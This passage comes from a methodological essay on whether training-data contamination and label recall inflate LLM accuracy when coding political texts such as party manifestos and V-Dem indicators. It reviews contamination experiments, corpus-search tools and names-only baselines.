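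Halterman and Keith also point to the low scores, which are better evidence than the registration requirement. Mistral-7B matched the official label on only 16 percent of the manifesto items in their development set, so it could have recalled the correct label for at most 16 percent of them. This limits how much recall can have inflated the model's score, but it does not show that the labels were absent from the training data. The limit is much weaker for a model that scores 60 percent, because recall could account for all of its matches.

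Halterman and Keith's second dataset records protests in the United States. The coded file is public, but it only links to the news reports, so they had to collect the text from the newspapers' sites. A model's training data could therefore include both the labels and the articles without pairing them. This separation is a better safeguard than a password because it still works after someone has copied the file.

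The third case shows that a claim about access can be wrong. Halterman and Keith write that the BFRS data on political violence in Pakistan are "not available online" and that the dataset's creators supplied them directly. But those creators, Bueno de Mesquita, Fair and colleagues (2014), state in *Measuring political violence in Pakistan* that the data and codebook are on the website of a Princeton research project. The International Growth Centre, which helped fund the work, also has a page, *Political violence in Pakistan*, that directs readers to "the dataverse" to download what looks like an earlier version, with 27,555 incidents.

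Halterman and Keith probably received a later version of the BFRS file that was not online, since they worked with 29,969 items and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues counted 28,731 incidents. Most of that version would still overlap with the online one. The BFRS file also poses a risk that the protest file does not, because it contains a short written summary of each incident alongside its category, and Halterman and Keith used those summaries as the texts to be coded. If the file was in a model's training data, the model was trained on the texts together with their labels.

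Pangakis and Wolken rely more heavily on restricted access in two papers. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024), they had GPT-4 repeat 27 coding tasks from 11 datasets used in published social-science articles. They obtained all the datasets from what they call password-protected archives or directly from the original researchers. They describe their results as "unlikely to be affected" by contamination. Later, when discussing why GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies, they suggest that the datasets were in protected archives "and thus not affected by memorization". In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), they repeat 14 such tasks and, on contamination, use only the weaker phrase "less prone".

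The cautious wording is easier to defend because many files in Dataverse, the archive they name as an example, have no password. According to Dataverse's *Finding and Using Data*, visitors can search for datasets and view the files of published ones without logging in. Downloading a public dataset also requires no key, according to documentation on CRAN, the main archive of R software. Depositors can restrict individual files, and a restricted file would support the claim much better. A validator who wants to rely on the archive should therefore report each file's access setting and when it took effect.

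Crawlers do visit these archives. In *Aggressive crawler bots*, a thread on a forum for Dataverse users, Yuyun W and Sizemore (2025) discuss bots that overload the servers. Yuyun W had changed the file that sets how often crawlers may visit, but the bots ignored it. Knowledgespeak reported in *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* that 90 percent of respondents to an April 2025 survey of open repositories said they often encountered aggressive bots. Operators usually assume that the bots are collecting training data, but they rarely know who sent them or what happened to the files. Heavy traffic in 2025 is also weak evidence that the developers of GPT-4 had collected the same files years earlier.

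Some of Pangakis and Wolken's datasets may be better protected from contamination by their dates than by passwords. Pangakis and Wolken chose articles from the previous three years, and a crawl could not have collected labels that nobody had posted before the model's training cutoff. This would have to be checked for each dataset, because some labels may have been online before the article was published.

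Using a closed dataset to test a model can also expose the data to the model's developer. Pangakis and Wolken sent more than 75,000 texts from such datasets to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and improved their prompts with examples that the model had got wrong. OpenAI therefore received the texts and at least a few of the human labels. This could not have affected the model they were testing, but anyone who validates a later OpenAI model on the same datasets would need to know what the company did with the data.

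The argument that restricted access kept labels out of the training data would be strongest for labels that have never left the research team, or that the team has shared only with people who agreed not to repost them. It is next strongest for a dataset whose public version separates the labels from the texts. It is weaker for a much-used dataset that requires registration, and it weakens every year as more people download the data and publish replication files.

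### Searching open training corpora

The developers of a few models have published the training corpus, so researchers don't have to infer what it contains from access rules. However, these corpora are so large that they are hard to search. Infini-gram indexes trillions of tokens so users can find an exact sequence of words without scanning the whole corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) introduces a version that needs much less storage and covers 45.6 terabytes of text. Users can search it through a web page or from a program, and retrieve the documents that contain a match.

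With this version, the researchers searched three large corpora for 24 widely used benchmarks and found non-trivial contamination in 12 of them. They also publish a bulletin that tracks contamination in new crawls. These are general benchmarks for language models, so the result cannot be applied to manifesto codes, but it does show that test material gets into training corpora quite often.

A validator could search for the manifesto codes in the same way. They would draw a few hundred coded quasi-sentences that are long and distinctive enough not to occur by chance, search for each one, and open the documents that contain it. Many will be copies of the manifesto from a party website, which show text contamination only. The validator is looking for documents that have the project's code or category name next to the sentence. Searching for the sentence and code as one string would be quicker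 but would miss many copies, because files may separate the two with a comma or a tab, or put the code first.

Exact matching can miss copies even when the validator searches for the sentence alone, because a corrected typo or a different kind of quotation mark is enough to prevent a match. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared Infini-gram with an ordinary web search for checking whether multiple-choice questions exist online, and Infini-gram was significantly less accurate. Part of the difference may be that some of the questions were on the web but not in the indexed corpora. For those questions, Infini-gram's results would be correct about the corpora, which is what a validator needs to know when the model trained on one of them.

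OLMoTrace, a tool from the developers of OLMo, finds passages in the training data that match the model's output word for word. This works well for a long answer that the model may have copied. It is of little help with coding political text, where the whole output is a number such as 504 or a phrase such as "welfare state expansion", which will match thousands of unrelated documents. The validator instead has to search the training data for the sentence being coded.

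Developers' own checks are unlikely to catch manifesto codes. *MixtureVitae* (2025) compared its open training corpus with the benchmarks on which it reports results. A team that never tests its models on manifestos would have no reason to include them in such a check. The method also works better on longer texts. It removed common words such as "the" and "of" and then looked for matching runs of 13 words. In Halterman and Keith's sample, the median manifesto item had 16 words before any such removal, and many would have fewer than 13 left. "National supports a policy of full employment and the dignity of labour" has only 12 to begin with. Unless the check joined neighbouring sentences, it would miss this sentence even if the corpus contained it with both its codes.

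If a search finds the codes in an open corpus built from Common Crawl, they were available to every developer who used the same releases, and a validator should assume that closed models may have trained on them. If the search does not find them, that is good evidence that they were not in the training data of a model trained on that corpus alone, such as OLMo before its later training stages. It is much weaker evidence for a GPT or Claude model, whose developers have other sources and do not publish a list of them.

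## Does training on the labels raise a model's score?

A model trained on the Manifesto Project's codes may not have stored them, and it may not use what it stored. To measure how much a leak raises a score, researchers have deliberately added test items to training data and compared the results with those from models trained without those items, or with results on items they held back. Nearly all the models were far smaller than those political scientists now use, so the experiments are better evidence of what the effect depends on than of how large it is in a current model.

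### Storing a label and using it

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) measured the two steps separately. They trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia mixed with sentences from film reviews. Each review sentence was immediately followed by its label, a sentiment rating on a five-point scale. A CSV file of coded manifesto sentences could look much the same. They included 1,000 test sentences in the mix and held back another 1,000. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary training examples, as was normal for BERT.

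They measured memorisation as how much more often the model filled in the right label for included sentences than for held-back ones before fine-tuning. Exploitation is the same difference in accuracy on the actual task after fine-tuning. With 200 copies of the data, the smaller BERT (110 million parameters) showed 60 points of memorisation and almost 40 of exploitation. With 100 copies in ten times as much Wikipedia text, the model had stored some of the labels (15 points of memorisation) but hardly used them on the task (less than 1 point of exploitation).

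That gap is less reassuring today. Researchers who code texts with an LLM usually skip fine-tuning and ask the model for the label directly, which is closer to Magar and Schwartz's test of memorisation than to their test of exploitation. Magar and Schwartz warned that prompting might amplify the use of memorised labels. They also cited research in which models like BERT memorised about a tenth as much as models trained to predict the next word, which include current LLMs.

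In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a next-word prediction model, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They added either the test texts alone or the texts with the questions and correct answers. One copy of the texts alone raised the F1 score for answering questions about a passage from 9.1 to 9.8, while one copy that included the answers raised it to 11.5. News summaries also improved most when the training data included the answers.

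The exception was classifying review sentences as positive or negative, the task most like text annotation. Training on the texts alone raised accuracy from 48 percent to 55 percent, but training on both texts and labels raised it only to 51 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that classification depends mainly on understanding the text, so leaked labels add little. But 56 percent of the sentences were positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three versions. The result therefore can't show much about models that can do the task.

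Jiang and colleagues also found that scores rose with more copies and then fell after about ten, sometimes below the clean model's. Later experiments have mostly not found this pattern. In a translation study that compared leaked texts with leaked pairs, Kocyigit and colleagues saw scores rise and then fall for some language pairs, but on average, more copies of the leaked pairs inflated scores more.

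### Copies, model size and the rest of the data

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, varied repetition and model size together. They scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random through the training data and held back 10,000 others. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that an influential study of a model called Chinchilla recommends for a given computing budget. The table shows accuracy in percent:

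| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by nearly 16. With 144 copies, all four models got almost every copied question right, however poorly they did on new questions.

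Training on more clean text reduced the gain from the copies. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but had no measurable effect at fifteen times that amount. The gain seems to depend on the amount of clean text relative to the size of the model.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) includes the largest controlled models in this line of work. It trained matched pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on clean data, and the other on data with test items inserted, each a random number of times between 1 and 256. In the 100-billion-token runs, one copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. The same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token runs, and the larger models memorised from fewer copies. Accuracy on held-back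 items from the same benchmarks barely improved and sometimes fell, so the gain came from remembering particular items rather than learning the task.

A single copy of a test item leaves only a faint trace in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried to tell inserted items from held-back ones by how well the model predicted them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their statistics scored 0.52 to 0.56 for items inserted once, 0.66 to 0.79 for items inserted 16 times, and at least 0.98 for items inserted 64 or more times.

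A trace can also be too weak to change any answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put up to 3,162 copies of a set of competition mathematics problems, with solutions, into the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Even one copy made the solutions noticeably easier for the models to predict. But scores stayed near those of clean models up to about 10 copies, then jumped at around 100.

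That threshold is probably too high for text annotation. The models had to write out whole solutions, some nearly 2,000 tokens long, and one wrong step could lead to a wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer solutions were harder to reproduce. A manifesto code is three digits, so a model has to memorise far less to get it right.

### When the leak happens and what comes after it

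Models can forget what they memorised as they train on other text. Bordt and colleagues inserted their questions early in a long training run of the 124-million-parameter model. After further training on five times the recommended amount of text, the model did no better on questions that had appeared 144 times in its training data than on held-back ones. When they cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, its advantage on the inserted questions shrank but never disappeared.

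They repeated the experiment with a partly trained OLMo-7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters. Training on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared. Two of the benchmarks kept a gain of about 2 points, and the other two showed no significant gain.

Kocyigit and colleagues saw less complete forgetting in their 8-billion-parameter translation model. They inserted the leaked pairs after 30, 60 or 90 percent of training, or spread them over the period from 30 to 90 percent. In German-to-English translation, with 100 copies, an early leak produced a spike of about 70 BLEU points that shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Later leaks produced smaller spikes but larger lasting gains, and spreading the copies out produced the largest lasting gain.

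Bordt and colleagues also found that copies had the strongest effect when they were spread evenly through training. This is worrying for public datasets, because their copies sit on many sites and developers usually shuffle the text. However, Wei and colleagues found more memorisation in the 1-billion-parameter Hubble models when all the copies came in the last quarter of training than when they were spread throughout. At the end of training, they could measure no memorisation of items that had appeared only in the first quarter.

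These studies agree that early leaks matter least, whereas Magar and Schwartz had found that early leaks produced the most exploitation. Training normally makes smaller adjustments to a model as it goes on. When Magar and Schwartz kept the adjustments the same size throughout, late leaks had more effect. They also measured exploitation after fine-tuning. The later studies did not use fine-tuning, so their results are the better guide to prompted LLMs.

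The volume of training text is more likely to cancel out the effect of a few leaked labels in small models than in large ones. The Llama 3 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than ten times the recommended amount for the version with 70 billion parameters but less than twice the recommended amount for the one with 405 billion. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the published training settings that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data, and the largest Llama 3 only the first 10 percent. Developers of closed models rarely publish the figures needed for such an estimate.

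Fine-tuning comes at the end of training, so little later training can dilute a leak. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) fine-tuned some models on test items and others only on a benchmark's training portion. It measured how much better each model did on the original wording of the test items than on a paraphrase, relative to a clean model. This gap was 0.187 for models trained on the test items and about zero for the others. So if a developer fine-tuned a model on the codes for some manifesto sentences, the inflation would probably be confined to those sentences, but a validator would not know which ones they were.

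Fine-tuning on other material can also weaken a model's memory of its earlier training data. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on different problems from the same benchmark, the models that had already trained on more than 10 copies of the test problems became worse at predicting the solutions to those problems.

### Whether text and label appear together

Leaked pairs of text and answer raised scores much more than leaked texts alone in both the translation study and most of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Kocyigit and colleagues also put the source sentences and the translations in the training data as separate items. This inflated scores more than the translations alone did, especially in the larger model, but less than the pairs did.

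Despite this, publishing labels and texts separately, as with the American protest dataset, is probably still a good safeguard for codes. A model can connect a translation to its source without having seen them together because they have the same content, whereas a sentence about pensions has no such connection to the number 504 in another file.

Format also matters, at least in smaller models. Wei and colleagues inserted items from a fill-in-the-blank test into the Hubble models' training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models in the original format. Accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, rewording a problem while keeping its numbers eliminated the entire gain.

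However, training can help even when the test is worded differently from the training text. When Wei and colleagues trained models on several paraphrases of invented biographies, the models could answer new kinds of questions about the people in them. Bordt and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points from training on reworded test questions.

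A manifesto file might contain a sentence followed by "504", while a validator's prompt contains the whole codebook and asks for a category name. A small model might not connect the code to the name, but a current one probably can, because the codebook, which defines 504 as welfare state expansion, is widely available online. The difference in format is therefore not much protection against contamination.

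### Can a next-word predictor memorise a CSV file?

Törnberg doubts that LLMs memorise the columns of CSV files, but experiments on real tables only partly support him. *Elephants Never Forget* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six well-known tables that were freely available before 2021 and on five that were not.

Both models could continue six well-known tables verbatim when given the opening rows. GPT-4 could also reproduce rows from the middle of four of them: Titanic (passengers on the ship), Iris (flower measurements), Wine and Diabetes. It could generate all of Iris and Wine. Neither model showed any memorisation of the other two, Adult (incomes from the US census) and Housing (Californian house prices), beyond the first rows.

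The likely reason is repetition, since analysts often print the first few rows of a table in the programming notebooks they publish. Table size probably matters too. The four tables that GPT-4 had memorised more fully have fewer than a thousand rows each, while Adult and Housing have tens of thousands. Open models, including the largest Llama 3.1, had usually memorised only the first rows of any table except Iris.

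The models showed no signs of having memorised rows from any of the five less available tables. One of these, a set of credit records from the company FICO, requires registration, as the Manifesto Project's sentence codes do. The models could give its column names but none of its rows. This is modest evidence that registration can prevent memorisation, but one table that few people have copied is not enough to show that it does so for a dataset as widely used as the Manifesto Project's.

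The researchers then asked the models to predict one column from the others, with 20 solved examples in the prompt. They repeated the task with small changes to numbers and names, and again with renamed columns and rounded values. The changes were meant to disguise the data without making the task harder. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows, with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, for comparison:

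| Table | Rows GPT-4 reproduced | Original | Slightly altered | Renamed and rounded | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Throughout | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Iris | Throughout | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wine | Throughout | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Diabetes | Throughout | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Adult | First rows only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Accuracy fell by about 6 points on average from the original to the renamed version. There was no similar drop on the five less available tables, so the changes themselves had not made the tasks harder.

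GPT-4 could reproduce rows of both Titanic and Diabetes, but disguising the data lowered its score by 16 points on Titanic and only 1 on Diabetes, a difference the average obscures. If it had been recalling the answers for Diabetes, it should have scored far above 0.74. This looks like the same gap between memorisation and exploitation that Magar and Schwartz found, but in a much larger model and without fine-tuning.

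Titanic may also be a special case, because its rows describe real people and a model could know from other sources who survived. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) show how strong the effect of such knowledge can be. They asked eight LLMs to correct errors in public tables about hospitals, films and beers. A separate check found no evidence that the models it covered had memorised rows. Yet when the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy in correcting the films' release years fell from 91 to 18 percent, although the table still contained the same candidate years. A score on a public table can therefore depend heavily on familiar names even if the model has not memorised the table.

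LLMs can memorise CSV files, but the clear cases are small, famous and widely copied files, so Törnberg's doubt is reasonable for an ordinary research dataset.

### Category shares and sentence codes

None of these experiments used Manifesto data, so any conclusion they support about it is an inference. The project's two kinds of data differ in how likely a model is to memorise them and in how much memorising them would raise its score.

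The main dataset, which has one row of category shares per manifesto, is more likely to have been partly memorised. Anyone can download it without an account, each new version repeats most of the old rows, and researchers copy it into their replication files. Papers also quote the left-right scores of well-known parties. But with more than 4,000 rows and dozens of columns of decimals, it is larger than any of the tables that GPT-4 had memorised throughout. A model has probably memorised little more than the first rows and the scores of some well-known parties.

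Memorising this table perfectly would make a model only slightly more accurate at coding sentences. Suppose a sentence fits two categories equally well, 504 (welfare state expansion) and 503 (equality). If the model has memorised that 504 makes up 12 percent of the manifesto and 503 makes up 4 percent, it can choose 504 and be right 75 percent of the time instead of 50. If one sentence in ten is ambiguous like this, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. Even this gain requires the model to identify the manifesto from a single sentence.

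By contrast, a file that puts each quasi-sentence next to its code has exactly the pairing that raised scores in the experiments, and each row a model recalls gives it an answer. But these rows are far more numerous, harder to obtain and less widely copied. If a typical coded sentence appeared only once or a few times among trillions of training tokens, most models would probably recall very few of the codes. If a model that codes with 65 percent accuracy recalled 2 percent of them, its score would rise by at most 0.7 percentage points.

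The worked examples in the coding instructions are much more exposed than that. They have appeared in several editions, in a book and in a software package, so models may have seen them often enough to memorise them. Kocyigit and colleagues found that even 100 copies had no effect on translation from three languages that were almost absent from the training data, so models may recall fewer codes for manifestos in languages with little text online.

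The recalled share would exceed this small estimate, and could badly distort a validation score, if a developer had fine-tuned a model on the coded sentences or included many copies of them late in the training of a very large model.

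## What do published results on party positions show about recall?

An LLM can place many parties on a left-right scale without being given any text they wrote. It may have memorised the scores that experts gave those parties in a published survey, which is label recall. Or it may infer a position from general information about the parties in its training data, such as news reports and encyclopaedia articles. Either process can produce high agreement with experts, and the published results rarely show which one did.

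### Party names and nothing else

Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, gave GPT-3.5 the names and countries of two European parties and asked which was more right-wing in a given year. They did this for every possible pair of parties around each of the nine European Parliament elections from 1979 to 2019, asked each question seven times, and kept the most common answer. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into a scale by giving each party i a score θ<sub>i</sub> such that

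P(LLM picks i over j as more right-wing) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>))

If two parties have equal scores, the LLM picks each half the time. If one is a point further right, the LLM picks it 73 percent of the time.

Denney and DiGiuseppe reran all 347,801 comparisons in *JEV versus LLMs* (October 2026), asking each question once. They used GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier OpenAI model; Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights are public; and JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The table shows how closely each scale correlates with three benchmarks, averaged over the available years:

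| Model | Chapel Hill experts | Voters (TEV) | Manifesto Project left-right scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| JEV | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

GPT-3.5, GPT-6 Luna and JEV agree most with the experts, and all four models agree least with the manifesto scores. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's scale reflects a party's reputation more than its stated policies. However, a model that had memorised the expert scores would also agree most with the experts. GPT-3.5's scale also correlated almost as well with a different index built from the same manifesto codes as it did with the experts, so the low figures in the last column may be due more to the project's left-right index than to the models.

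Denney and DiGiuseppe tried to separate label recall from general knowledge. If JEV had memorised the expert scores, it should place parties in the expert survey more accurately than parties the survey left out. They compared JEV's placements with manifesto scores, because these exist for most parties in both groups. The correlation was 0.62 for the surveyed parties and 0.47 for the rest, which is consistent with label recall. But 774 of the 966 cases without an expert score came from countries that the survey did not cover that year, and JEV may have less general knowledge of politics in those countries. Denney and DiGiuseppe conclude that the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

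Di Leo and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 did equally well on years after its training data ended, though they want a more thorough test. The model cannot have memorised scores from those years, but it could have relied on a party's earlier scores or reputation, because most parties move little from one election to the next. GPT-3.5 was no better than existing measures at tracking how parties moved over time, as one would expect if it relied on largely fixed information about each party.

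### Country names and nothing else

A similar experiment with countries gives better evidence about label recall. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a database in which country experts rate features of political systems, such as media bias against the opposition, on short scales. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to rate 171 countries on 54 V-Dem indicators, giving them only the country's name, the year 2023, and V-Dem's question with its answer scale. On average, GPT-4o's answers correlated with the expert codes at 0.64 and Llama's at 0.50.

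They chose V-Dem's 2024 release because it came out after both models' training cutoffs, and they write that this rules out contamination. The timing does rule out recall of the 2023 codes, but earlier releases were already public and few codes change in a year. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's rerun, which used 53 of the indicators, only 877 of 9,041 codes differed from those for 2022, so a model that had memorised the 2022 codes would have matched about 90 percent of the 2023 ones.

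The codes that changed are the most informative. Denney and DiGiuseppe report how often each model gave exactly the same code as V-Dem:

| Model | All codes | Codes that changed since 2022 | 2023 codes public before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 36% | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 29% | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 35% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 38% | Yes |
| JEV | 54% | 36% | Yes |

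All five models did worse on the changed codes. Models that had memorised codes from earlier years would show this pattern, but so would models whose general knowledge was out of date. Codes that have just changed may also be harder to judge.

Even so, label recall probably explains little of the agreement. No model came near the 90 percent that memorising the 2022 codes would give. The three newer models could have learned the 2023 codes in training, which should have narrowed the gap on the changed codes, but their gap was as large as that of the two older models. Weidmann and colleagues also found that GPT-4o rated about 80 percent of countries as less democratic than the experts did, while Llama rated 97 percent as more democratic. Memorised codes would not produce such one-sided errors, but general knowledge combined with a model's own bias would.

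### The case for a names-only baseline

A model can closely match benchmark party positions without being given any manifestos, so a study that supplies them should also report how well the model does without them. This names-only baseline has to use the same model, parties, years, issues and benchmark, with the manifesto removed from the prompt.

Suppose a model's positions correlate with the experts' at 0.84 when it sees only party names, and at 0.88 when it also reads the manifestos. Squaring these correlations shows that the first set of positions accounts for 70.6 percent of the variation in expert scores, and the second for 77.4 percent. Reading the manifestos adds about 7 percentage points, but a paper that reported only the 0.88 would seem to show that the model reads them very well.

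If a party's manifesto matches its reputation, a model can reach the same position by reading the text or by relying on general knowledge, and the score does not show which it did. A high baseline therefore does not mean that the model ignored the text. The most informative parties are those whose manifestos depart from their reputations.

As with familiar texts, general knowledge does not inflate the score if the model knows the parties in the target corpus as well as those in the validation data. But if a researcher wants to measure how a party's manifesto differs from its reputation, general knowledge will distort the result even for famous parties.

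### Coding single sentences

A names-only baseline scores much lower on sentence codes, because every party's manifesto uses dozens of categories. Recall of individual codes could still raise a model's score, but the published scores limit how large this effect could be.

We can learn little about current LLMs from Halterman and Keith's low zero-shot scores, but their fine-tuning result is still a useful comparison. After Mistral-7B was trained on about 8,000 coded quasi-sentences, its score on held-out ones rose from 0.15 to 0.38. Labelled examples can therefore teach a model a good deal about the scheme without any recall of the test labels.

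*Right Domain, Wrong Code* (November 2026) reports the newest figures, from its benchmark ManifestoBench. Four cheap models chose the correct code out of 56 for between 21.1 percent (Mistral Small 4) and 34.3 percent (GPT-5.4-nano) of the benchmark's 150,000 quasi-sentences. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 Max, scored between 30.9 and 48.4 percent on a subset of 30,000. All eight ran with little or no reasoning, and more capable models now exist. Rare categories make up more of the benchmark than of real manifestos, so its scores are not comparable with Halterman and Keith's.

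ManifestoBERTa, the Manifesto Project's own classifier, was fine-tuned on the project's codes. In the benchmark's test on 160 manifestos outside the classifier's training data, it was right 51.9 percent of the time. None of the eight LLMs, each tested on its own set of sentences, did better, so recall is not needed to explain their scores.

It could still have contributed. If a model recalls a share m of the codes perfectly and codes the rest with accuracy a, an observed score of 0.484 implies

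m = (0.484 − a) / (1 − a)

The best of the eight models has recalled about 6 percent of the labels if its accuracy without recall is 0.45, and about 21 percent if that accuracy is only 0.35.

The errors also look more like those of a coder who understands the topic but not the scheme. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose the right policy domain for 57.0 percent of the sentences but the right code for only 31.9 percent, so about a quarter of its answers had the right domain but the wrong code, whereas a recalled label would have had both right. When the researchers told the cheap models the correct domain and listed only its codes, the models still got 44.6 to 49.8 percent of answers wrong.

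Human coders made some of these errors. The benchmark contains 590 sentences that occur more than once, word for word, in the same manifesto. For 161 of them (27 percent), the published codes differ between occurrences. A model given only the sentence cannot match both codes.

Denney and DiGiuseppe also used Manifesto codes, but for a much narrower task. They drew a random tenth of the project's corpus, 121,877 sentences, and asked each model how likely it was that a sentence concerned the European Union, to check whether the models' stated probabilities were accurate. The errors were small for every model because few sentences concern the EU, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would choose among all the categories.

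### Eighteen British manifestos

Le Mens and Gallego used LLMs to place 18 British manifestos, one each from Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats at every general election from 1987 to 2010. A model rated each sentence separately, and they averaged the ratings for each manifesto. The benchmark came from political scientists who had coded the same sentences. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, who reran the study, GPT-4o's positions correlated with the experts' at 0.98 on economic policy and 0.94 on social policy. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.98 and 0.95.

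With only three parties, knowing the party could take a model a long way. Imagine a model that ignores the text and gives every manifesto its party's average position. Its correlation with the benchmark would be

r = √(variation between parties / total variation)

A model that always gave each party its average expert score would match GPT-4o's correlation of 0.98 on economic policy if 96 percent of the variation in the expert scores lay between the parties, and its 0.94 on social policy if 88 percent did. Anyone with the expert scores can calculate these shares. A better check would subtract each party's average from both GPT-4o's scores and the experts' scores, then correlate what remains. Even that would not entirely rule out general knowledge, because a model that can work out the year may know that Labour moved towards the centre in the 1990s.

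The design makes recall a less likely explanation. The model received one sentence at a time, and the prompt did not name the party. A sentence that begins "Labour will" identifies the party, but many sentences do not. To recall a manifesto's published position, the model would first have to identify the manifesto from a single sentence.

The task is also too easy to be a good test of which models read well. The other models in the original study scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on economic policy, but between −0.52 and 0.86 on the speeches about coal subsidies. Averaging about a thousand ratings per manifesto cancels many errors, and the parties were probably far enough apart for even a weak model to separate them.

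### Benoit and colleagues' case against leakage

Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed argument that leakage has not affected a result, in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, an article for the *American Journal of Political Science*. They took 235 manifestos in 21 languages and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each write a short English summary of what each manifesto says on each of six issues. Each model then scored every summary from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged up to 18 scores per manifesto and issue, and compared the averages with expert surveys of the same parties.

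To see how much agreement was possible, they repeatedly split one survey's experts into two random groups and correlated the groups' average scores:

| Issue | LLMs with experts | Experts with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Social policy | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 |

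The LLMs agree with the experts about as well as experts agree with each other on every issue except decentralisation. But the experts had rated the parties, not the manifestos, so a model could do well here from general knowledge. Benoit and colleagues did not run a names-only baseline on these six issues. They offer several other arguments, which count against label recall and general knowledge to different degrees:

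| Argument | Against label recall | Against general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The summaries were new texts | Hardly | No |
| The answer scale was different | Only against exact copying | No |
| Agreement was weak on decentralisation | To some extent | Only together with the manifestos' content |
| A model denied using stored scores | No | No |
| Masking party names changed little | Yes, at the scoring stage | Yes, at the scoring stage |
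| Coalition positions had no published scores | Yes, for coalitions | No |

Testing models on new summaries does not rule out recall of expert scores. The models wrote the summaries during the study, so they could not have trained on them, which would be good evidence against recall of sentence codes because those belong to particular texts. But an expert score belongs to a party, a year and an issue, so a model that can identify the party can recall the score whatever text it is given. A model can also draw on general knowledge earlier, when it reads the full manifesto and writes the summary.

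Benoit and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's summaries often reported no explicit statement on an issue but inferred a position from the manifesto's general outlook. Only 9 percent of scores based on its summaries were missing, against 21 percent for Claude's. If GPT-4o was using knowledge of the parties to infer positions, that did not help on decentralisation, where scores based on its summaries correlated with the experts' scores at 0.21 to 0.29, compared with 0.41 to 0.50 for scores based on Claude's summaries.

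They also write that the models had no access to the expert datasets. The Common Crawl search by Di Leo and colleagues gives this some support, but the developers of the three models have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot confirm it. Half of the study's runs included a few expert scores in the prompt as examples, but the runs without examples did about as well.

The models answered on a seven-point scale with a description for every point, while most of the expert surveys used 11 or 20 points. This makes exact copying unlikely, but a model could still recall a score and convert it, which would hardly change the correlation. A model that had stored an 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 could convert it to 1 + 6 × 0.8 = 5.8 and answer 6. For the European Union, the article's list of survey questions shows a seven-point scale, so the scale doesn't make exact copying unlikely there.

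Benoit and colleagues argue that models retrieving expert scores should have done well on all six issues, including decentralisation, where they did not. This is reasonable evidence against wholesale label recall but weaker evidence against partial recall, because a model may have memorised only the most discussed scores, and few people discuss scores on decentralisation. General knowledge could be uneven in the same way, since a model may have learned that a party opposes the European Union but not its position on regional government. Noise also played a part, as two runs of the whole procedure, about three months apart, correlated at only 0.69 on decentralisation.

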